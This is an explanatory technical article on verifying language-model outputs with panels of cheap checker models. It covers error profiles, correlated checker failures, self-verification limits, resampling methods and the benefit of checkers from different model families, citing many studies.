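# Checking AI Model Outputs with Several Cheap Models That Disagree

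## What it means to check one model with several cheap ones

Language models make mistakes, and people who use their output in bulk cannot read all of it. A common remedy is to have another model read each task and output and judge whether the output is correct. The strongest model available is the obvious choice, but it is usually expensive. A cheaper method is to ask several small models whether the output is correct and look at where they agree and disagree.

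*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) describes a test built from the employee handbook of the retailer Lane Crawford. In one example, the source text states that the store operates from 9 AM to 5 PM, Sunday to Saturday. Asked for the working hours, a large model gives the correct times but says they apply only Monday to Friday. Cheung's method gives the source text, the question and the answer to two small models, Qwen2 (about 1.5 billion parameters) and MiniCPM (2.4 billion), and asks each to judge the answer with a yes or a no. The two might disagree, with Qwen2 answering yes and MiniCPM answering no. Partly correct answers like this one were harder for every method in the test than completely wrong ones.

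When two models give conflicting answers, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way of testing many models on one application, treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults, and disagreement as strong evidence that something is worth checking. In that project, the testers had already accepted a wrong translation, and the error came to light when a second model, tried for its lower cost, disagreed on the same item.

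The generator is the model that wrote the answer. Qwen2 and MiniCPM are checkers (called "verifiers" or "judges" in many papers). A checker flags an output it judges to be wrong. A panel is several checkers whose verdicts on the same output are combined.

### Counting detections and false alarms

To find out how good a checker is, one needs outputs whose correctness people have already settled. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, has a usable set. A language-model judge graded answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two of the researchers graded them by hand. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results were these:

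| | Answer is wrong | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 271 | 108 | 379 |
| Checker passes it | 9 | 612 | 621 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags (271 of 280, or 97%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags (108 of 720, or 15%). Together, these two rates are the checker's error profile. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong (28%). The precision of a flag is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (271 of 379, or 72%).

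Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the checker. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the same checker reviews a generator that is wrong only 2% of the time, 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker flags about 19 of them. It also flags 147 of the 980 correct ones. Precision drops from 72% to about 12%, so a reviewer must check eight or nine flags to find one real mistake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports this problem in tools that look for invented citations, whose false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%. It concludes that false alarms limit where people can deploy such tools, because a person has to review every flag.

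The calculation holds the error profile fixed while the base rate falls, which is generous because a better generator may also make subtler mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one checker whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger.

Checkers also differ in how readily they flag. A conservative checker flags rarely, so both numbers in the top row of the table shrink. On these 1,000 answers it might flag 140 wrong ones and 15 correct ones, for a detection rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a precision of 90%. An aggressive checker flags readily. It might catch 277 of the wrong answers and also flag 360 correct ones, for rates of 99% and 50% and a precision of 43%. (Both checkers are invented for the arithmetic.)

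Neither rate means much alone. A program that flagged every output would have a perfect detection rate, and one that flagged outputs by coin toss would score 50% on both rates. The gap between the two rates, which statisticians call Youden's index, measures how well a checker tells bad outputs from good ones. The gap is 48 points for the invented conservative checker and 49 for the aggressive one, so they are about equally good by this measure, though the conservative one misses more bad outputs and the aggressive one flags more good ones. Real checkers can differ in the same way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs that averaged 96.5% accuracy and found that, on the items where the judges nearly agreed, some made only false-positive errors and others only false-negative ones.

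### Labels that change meaning between papers

The meaning of "false positive" in this literature depends on whether researchers treat correctness or error as the thing to be found. Gupta and Joshi, who study checkers used to hand out rewards in training, use the term for a wrong answer that earns a reward, which is a missed error. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use it the same way, as does *Beyond Case Law*, where the 108 false alarms in the table above appear as false negatives. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, do the reverse and use it for a correct proof that is rejected. When they report that small models have high false-negative rates, they mean that small models let flawed proofs through, but a reader using Lu and colleagues' definition would conclude that small models reject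 correct proofs.

Some researchers avoid this problem by using plainer names. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, write "false-accept" and "false-reject", and *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses "over-acceptance" and "over-rejection". From here on, "detection" means flagging a wrong output and "false alarm" means flagging a correct one, whatever the original paper called them.

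"Conservative" needs the same care. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) calls GPT-5.4 a conservative judge because it sometimes withheld credit from answers that human experts would have passed. This is nearly the opposite of the sense defined above, in which a conservative checker flags answers sparingly.

### Three claims about cheap panels

The case for a cheap panel rests on three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

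One claim is that several cheap checkers can match one strong one. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) credits a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues with showing that a diverse panel of smaller models can outperform a single large judge, but its own results are less encouraging. Of the 16 small judges it tested, the best, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time, and majority votes among three of the top judges added 0.06 percentage points. Those judges also had the reference answer, which makes the job much easier than it was for the two models checking shop hours against a paragraph of text. Naik and colleagues got a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, to match Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging proofs, but they did it with twelve calls to the same model under eight different prompts. Their result supports cheap checking, but it's less clear that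 it supports using a panel of different models.

Another claim is that differences in how readily checkers flag outputs are useful. A flag from a conservative checker is strong evidence of an error, and a pass from an aggressive one is strong evidence that the output is fine. In the invented example, only 3 of the 363 answers that the aggressive checker passes are wrong. Outputs that the aggressive checker flags but the conservative one passes can go to someone better qualified. This works even if the aggressive checker flags everything the conservative one does and more. In that case, though, a single checker that gave a graded score could do the same job, and the second model is worth using only if it also catches errors that the first one misses.

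*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev, a cheap checker that generates no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev, the more permissive of the two, was right on 41 claims that Astra got wrong, and Astra was right on 34 that Jev got wrong. Both were wrong on another 66, whereas about 22 would be expected if their errors were independent.

The remaining claim is that a model cannot be relied on to catch its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different model family (a developer's line of related models). They attribute this to models favouring solutions that resemble their own reasoning. But Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing its own work in a fresh session, did not score significantly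 differently from GPT-5.4 reviewing the same work. A lightweight outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. Song had planted the errors, however, so the experiment does not show how well Claude finds mistakes it makes itself.

### The independence argument

The simplest argument for a panel is that one checker can catch errors another misses. If two checkers each miss 30% of wrong outputs, and the panel flags an output whenever either checker does, a wrong output gets through only when both miss it. If they miss independently, that happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. A third such checker would reduce this to 2.7%.

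The rule also increases false alarms, by the same reasoning. If each checker flags 15% of correct outputs, two independent ones together flag 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. Whether the extra detection is worth the extra false alarms depends on the base rate of errors and the consequences of a flag.

Everything depends on the word "independently". It means that among the wrong outputs, learning that one checker missed an item tells you nothing about whether the other missed it too. (The same has to hold, separately, among the correct ones.) *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version under exactly this assumption. Accept an output only if every checker accepts it, and each checker multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by the ratio

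(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*),

which is the rate at which it accepts correct outputs over the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Since the odds multiply, the number of checkers needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability wanted. For the two checkers above the ratio is 0.85 / 0.30, or about 2.8, so each one nearly triples the odds.

The theorem is sound, but two checkers that each miss 30% of wrong outputs will both miss 9% of them only if their misses are independent. The joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same item, to 30%, if they always do. Independence can fail even when neither model has copied the other. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are easy to catch, so that each checker misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. Each checker still misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both checkers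 miss 1% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of the total. Shared training data can push the figure higher. In one measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers had this argument half a century ago. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a system runs all the versions and compares their results. They conjectured that independent work would make identical faults much rarer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and found that the versions did not fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) calls this the first large-scale test of the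 assumption.

Eckhardt and Lee explain this with a probability model in which separate teams find the same inputs difficult, as with the easy and hard halves above. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that these teams' failures could in principle overlap even less than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that using diverse versions still improves reliability somewhat over using a single one.

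In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with language models as the programmers. They had 14 models write programs for three old contest problems and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input. Pairing improved reliability by an amount that varied with the problem, the programming language and the generation settings, but correlated failures remained.

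Machine learning researchers applied the same idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, a 2000 review by Dietterich, states that for a group of classifiers to beat its best member, the members must be accurate, meaning better than chance, and diverse, meaning that they err on different inputs. In its example, 21 classifiers are each wrong 30% of the time, and if their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.6% of the time. People who built ensembles could create some of the diversity themselves, for instance by training each member on a different sample of the data, but someone who assembles a panel from finished language models has to choose models that already differ.

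A more recent precursor, which needs only one model, is self-consistency. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It samples several answers to a question from the same model and keeps the most common one. Others then used disagreement among the samples as a warning sign, reasoning that fabricated answers will differ from sample to sample. But repeated sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified such errors and added cross-checks with other models to catch them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) replaces repeated sampling with a single pass by a second model over the finished answer. The method works between models of the same size, provided they come from different families.

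## Finding out how many of its own mistakes the model catches

The cheapest way to check a model's output is self-verification, which means asking the same model to judge it. This takes one extra call and no new model, so it is the baseline for a panel of checkers. A panel is worth its added cost only if it catches enough of the errors that the generator misses when asked to check its own output.

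You can measure how many of its own mistakes a model catches by sending its graded outputs back to it, asking for a verdict on each, and working out its error profile as you would for any other checker. The wrong outputs it passes are worth keeping, because outside checkers will have to catch them. You can also have a model check itself without giving a verdict, by asking it the same question several more times and flagging the original answer if the new ones differ from it.

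### Self-correction made early models worse

Most early experiments tested self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer and then takes the further step of rewriting it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with no outside help. On 200 grade-school maths problems from the benchmark GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell much further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and a request to reconsider may push a model towards one of them. The researchers tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy above its starting point.

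Self-correction can lower accuracy even when the model is a fair judge. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* as before, suppose the model repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers it flags and spoils a share *s* of the correct ones. Accuracy then changes by

*bdr* − (1 − *b*)*fs*.

GPT-4 initially got 4.5% of its answers wrong, so perfect checking and repair could have raised its accuracy by only 4.5 points, whereas changing one correct answer in ten to a wrong one would have lowered it by more than nine. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the reference answers to decide when to stop, which sets the false-alarm rate to zero. When Huang and colleagues used the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 75.9% to 84.3%.

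They also compared methods using the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, got 83.0% of the problems right. A majority vote over nine separate responses got 88.2%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured GPT-4's verdicts separately from its rewriting, using puzzles that a short program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem in disguised vocabulary. The table's detection and false-alarm rates describe GPT-4's verdicts on proposed solutions. The last two columns give its score on 100 puzzles of each kind,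 with one attempt and with repeated self-critique.

| Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Gap (points) | Solved, one attempt | Solved, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 69 | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | −2 | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 15.5% | 66 | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 | 4% | 0% |

The 93.5% detection rate on graph colouring would look excellent on its own. But GPT-4 flagged almost everything, and correct colourings slightly more often than wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless. Overall accuracy hides this too. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 72.4% of the colourings, and a program that flagged all of them would have scored 76.4%. In Blocksworld, where the verdicts did separate good plans from bad, self-critique raised the score. (They were about as good in Game of 24, where the score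 slipped from five puzzles to three, too few to mean much.)

GPT-4 could often produce a correct answer but fail to identify it as correct. When Stechly and colleagues replaced its verdicts with those of an exact checking program and allowed it up to 25 guesses, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 44% of the colourings. When given expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated 24 and still rejected the expression.

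### Newer models

These experiments used models from 2023. In *SIEVE*, Kim ran a similar test on six recent small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Kim tested each model under four conditions: no check, a simple self-check, a self-check done in a separate role, and a check by an outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, the simple self-check improved none of the six. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, while the drops for Qwen3.5-9B and one of the Gemma models were small enough to be noise. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, some Gemma models appeared to gain from self-checking, but those gains were also within the margin of error.

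GSM8K is an easy test for models like these, so revising their answers could fix few mistakes but spoil many correct answers, as with GPT-4 in 2023. The models' small size may also be a problem. Yan, Lin and colleagues found in *Entrospect* that Self-Refine, a standard loop of critique and revision, does not reliably improve the answers of models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

Gemini, the outside checker in Kim's study, also made mistakes. It raised false alarms on 0% to 14.4% of the correct GSM8K answers, depending on which model had written them, and it accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma models. The 89.5% figure may be based on few answers, since a model that does well on GSM8K makes few mistakes. Still, it is a reason to test an outside checker on the specific model it will review, rather than assume that a more capable model will catch the mistakes the generator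 missed.

Self-verification can also mean choosing among several attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times and then choose the best answer. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that this recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. A majority vote did not recover the full improvement either, because on problems this hard the correct answer may appear only once or twice among the eight.

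Jain also reports that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. With 86 problems, those differences are only three problems and two, so they are weak evidence against panels of cheap models. The evidence that the gap widens as generators improve is also weak, since it comes from comparing only two models.

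An earlier paper, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them. But *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) got useful self-verification from an ordinary model with no special training by sampling very many answers, and it stresses the value of having the model compare candidates directly with one another. Such self-selection takes many calls, which reduces the savings from not using a second model.

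### Why a model passes its own mistakes

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake. It may also have the knowledge but not use it, because the prompt doesn't ask it to look for mistakes. Or it may check the answer and still accept it, because the answer rests on the kind of reasoning it would produce again. The first problem calls for a checker with more knowledge, the second for a better prompt, and the third for a checker that reasons differently.

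Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. It puts the same mistake in front of a model in two ways. In one version the user's message contains both the question (what is 1 + 1?) and the wrong answer (3). In the other, the wrong answer sits at the start of the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. The text is identical and only the label showing who wrote it changes. If the model corrects the user and not itself, it had the knowledge. The blind spot is

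1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's),

so it is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from a mistake labelled as its own.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 448 solutions with real errors made by language models. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It appeared even on the trivial questions, where ignorance can't explain it. The same test could be run on two Anthropic models, and the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

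Adding the word "Wait" after the planted mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, went from 11.7% to 86.8% correct, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot to begin with. Tsui attributes this difference to training data. The typical example in common instruction datasets contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two large datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and the effect carried over to mathematics even though almost none of the examples were mathematical.

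Labelling text as the model's own seems to be part of why the model misses mistakes in it. In the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui found a direction that tracks whether text belongs to the user or the model. Pushing the activations towards the "user" end made the models correct more of the mistakes presented as their own. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along that direction, so it must work in some other way.

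When Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is the study's most relevant result for someone deciding whether to build a panel. The 64.5% figure comes from planted mistakes that the models could mostly fix, and real mistakes are harder because a model tends to make them where its knowledge is weak. The benchmark can't measure false alarms because every item contains a mistake. A prompt that makes a model look for mistakes in its answers might also make it flag correct ones, as GPT-4 did with graph colouring. It's therefore worth trying a checking prompt that includes "Wait" on correct outputs before relying on it.

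Changing the label does not test the remaining explanation, that a model favours its own way of reasoning, because the reasoning stays the same whoever is credited with it. In the GSM8K part, GPT-4.1 wrote the inserted errors, so they may not have resembled errors the tested model would make. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from comparing checkers, as Lu and colleagues did. Models missed about 90% of real mistakes even when these were attributed to someone else. They could have missed them because of this preference or because they lacked the knowledge to spot them, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

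### Smaller steps, training and the choice of task

Changing the form of the answer can improve self-verification. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have a model write its reasoning as separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction. The model then checks the whole answer. If it flags the answer, it identifies the first faulty step, returns to the point just before that step and continues from there. This repeats until the model accepts the result, finds no faulty step or runs out of rounds.

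The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When told which answers were wrong, the models fixed 34% more of them with this method than with the same procedure on ordinary unbroken reasoning. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the model had gone back far enough to remove the first error. Separate steps help a model find where it went wrong once it has been told that its answer is wrong.

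Detecting mistakes is still the hard part. When the models judged their own answers, they caught 75.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 25.1% of the correct ones over all rounds. Both rates rose in later rounds. Some of this rise is probably a selection effect, because accepted answers leave the loop and later rounds contain the questions on which the model is least likely to accept an answer. Either way, a model that keeps checking until it accepts an answer will end up rejecting answers very readily, including correct ones.

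Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, it lowers accuracy when fewer than about 27% of the initial answers are wrong (it breaks even when 0.108*b* = 0.039(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share that are wrong at first). This threshold is only a rough guide, because the rates are averages over very different models and tests and would change with the base rate, but it is consistent with the losses on GSM8K and the gain in Blocksworld.

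Samanta and colleagues also tried hiding the answer during part of the check. The model wrote questions about the facts and calculations that its answer relied on, answered them without seeing the original, and then compared its new answers with the original. Pooled over all eight models, this change of prompt alone raised the detection rate slightly, from 55% to 59%, without increasing false alarms.

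Training can do more, at least for small models. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one version for solving problems and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. Each batch of judging tasks had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the second version could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The researchers then had both versions judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

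| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The percentages are shares of correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check them, but that learning to check improves solving. The results for the two smaller models support the part about checking, but for the 7-billion-parameter model the two kinds of training came out within a point of each other. Nobody has shown how they compare for much larger models. When the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used its own verdicts to adjust a majority vote, its score rose modestly, from 55.2% to 56.4% on one benchmark and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another. Before training, the same adjustment had made little difference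 or lowered the score.

Only people who can train the generator can use this method. Self-training also has a weakness, because a model that learns from its own verdicts can't use a correct answer as a good example if it rejects that answer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) identifies these false alarms as an important bottleneck for this reason. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Gemma 3 1B accepted only 32% of the correct answers, and the best improvement in that comparison raised this to 36%.

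How well a model checks itself also depends on the task. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then recorded the probability each gave to "True" when asked if its answer was correct. Phalod measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, but 0.667 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to give higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also judge it true when asked to check, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

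Describing the job as an audit, rather than asking a plain question, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge. Model size was not a good guide to performance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B but did no better than chance on either test.

Phalod also compared self-verification with the total probability the model assigned to the words of the option it chose, which is available without an extra call. If one keeps only the highest-scoring half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on ARC-Challenge, 12.1% of them are wrong when self-verification does the scoring and 14.8% when the probability does. On TruthfulQA the figures are 35.1% and 25.7%, so the extra call made the results worse there. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods did not always choose the same option. Where a provider reveals these probabilities,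 self-verification is worth an extra call only if it beats them.

### Asking again instead of asking for a verdict

Resampling, the other kind of self-check, doesn't require the model to judge its own answers, so it avoids the trouble with verdicts. It still misses errors that the model makes every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's most likely answer to a question and draw 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 16 mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent.

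They then measured, again by AUROC, how well four models' errors could be told from correct answers, with self-consistent errors in one set and all other errors in another. Semantic entropy, a standard resampling method, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on ordinary errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance and sometimes worse. This follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is zero and the answer looks as safe as possible, while some correct answers vary slightly and look more suspicious. Drawing 50 samples instead of 15 would not change that.

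Asking the model for a verdict worked better than repetition on self-consistent errors. The probability of "True" scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on these errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on other errors. That is still poor for some models, but the two self-checks are worth running together because a direct question sometimes catches an error that repetition can't.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama models of different sizes. Ordinary errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If this pattern holds for newer models, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

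Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students asked GPT-4.1 models each assigned question 50 times, producing 265,000 samples. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. Agreement among the 50 samples weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

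The largest model gave the least useful signal. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the results, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. Suppose one flags every majority answer with less than 80% agreement. Ding's figures then imply roughly these error profiles:

| Model on GPQA | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
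|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% |

GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on these questions, but it was more consistent, so this check misses about 70% of its errors. Claude Opus 4.7 was even more consistent in a smaller test of 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. The same rule would have flagged about 5 of its 20 wrong answers and 1 of its 28 correct ones. Resampling a very consistent model is therefore a conservative check that flags few correct answers but also misses most errors.

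Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1-mini settled on the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Anyone who resamples multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, so that position bias shows up as disagreement at no extra cost. Other confident errors were harder to remove. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran it, whatever prompt they had written, though a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys.

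Ding compared the self-checks on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, the model's stated confidence 0.21, and the probability of "True" 0.19, but with so few questions the order could easily change. The checks can also be combined. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues that weights each sampled answer by the model's confidence in it. This method matched or beat ordinary voting with fewer samples. But weighting cannot change the result when all the samples agree, so it cannot correct self-consistent errors.

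Resampling is more dependable for saving money. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate unchanged.

Another model is useful for catching the errors that survive both self-checks, and many of those errors seem to be specific to one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They used this to build a detector that reads a second model's internal activations as it processes the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half its size, raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The questions in that study were trivia and school-level science. On the harder GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1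 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and had settled on the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as often as chance would predict.

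## Choosing checkers that differ from the generator and from each other

Catching the errors that a model misses in its own checks requires a checker that works differently. The smallest change is to give the output to the same model in a fresh session, so that it reads the work without the conversation that produced it. A larger change is to use another model from the same family, often a smaller and cheaper one. The largest is to use a model from a different family, though the two may still share a lot of training data.

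### Measuring what a checker adds

Lu and colleagues compared these choices on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Most comparisons used the 21 of their 37 models that had been through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model judged its own answers (self-verification), answers from other models in its family (intra-family verification) and answers from models in other families (cross-family verification). The prompt described every answer as a student's, so self-verification was close to a review in a fresh session.

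They scored each pairing by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

gain = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*)] − (1 − *b*).

Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. One checker accepts every answer, so 90% of its verdicts are correct, but its gain is zero. A second checker flags 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 correct ones, so only 87% of its verdicts are correct. However, 81 of the 85 answers it accepts are correct, or 95.3%, which is a gain of 5.3 points. Only the second checker is worth paying for, despite its lower accuracy, because it alone improves on the generator's 90%.

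Verifier gain also predicts the improvement from letting the generator retry until the checker accepts an answer. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *q* the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The process ends with a correct answer on the first attempt with probability *p*, on the second with probability (1 − *p* − *q*)*p*, and so on. These probabilities sum to *p* / (*p* + *q*), which is the share of accepted answers that are correct (0.81 / 0.85 in the example). Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairings with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the calculated gain matched the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

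The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which can make resampling look better than it is. For example, a generator might always solve half the questions and never solve the other half, while its checker catches 80% of wrong answers and raises no false alarms. Accepted answers are then 83% correct, up from 50% without the checker, but resampling doesn't produce any more correct answers because the rejected questions are all ones the generator never solves. The 83% figure is still correct for someone who only wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer.

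Verifier gain also doesn't account for false alarms. The invented conservative and aggressive checkers from the first section separate good answers from bad about equally well, yet the conservative one has a gain of 11 points and the aggressive one 27. The aggressive checker gets its higher gain by rejecting half of the correct answers. That may be fine if a new attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but not if a person has to read every flagged answer.

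### How much family matters

In Lu and colleagues' tests, self-verification produced small gains, checking by another model in the same family produced larger ones, and checking by a model from a different family produced the largest. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. The difference came from wrong answers that the checkers accepted. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

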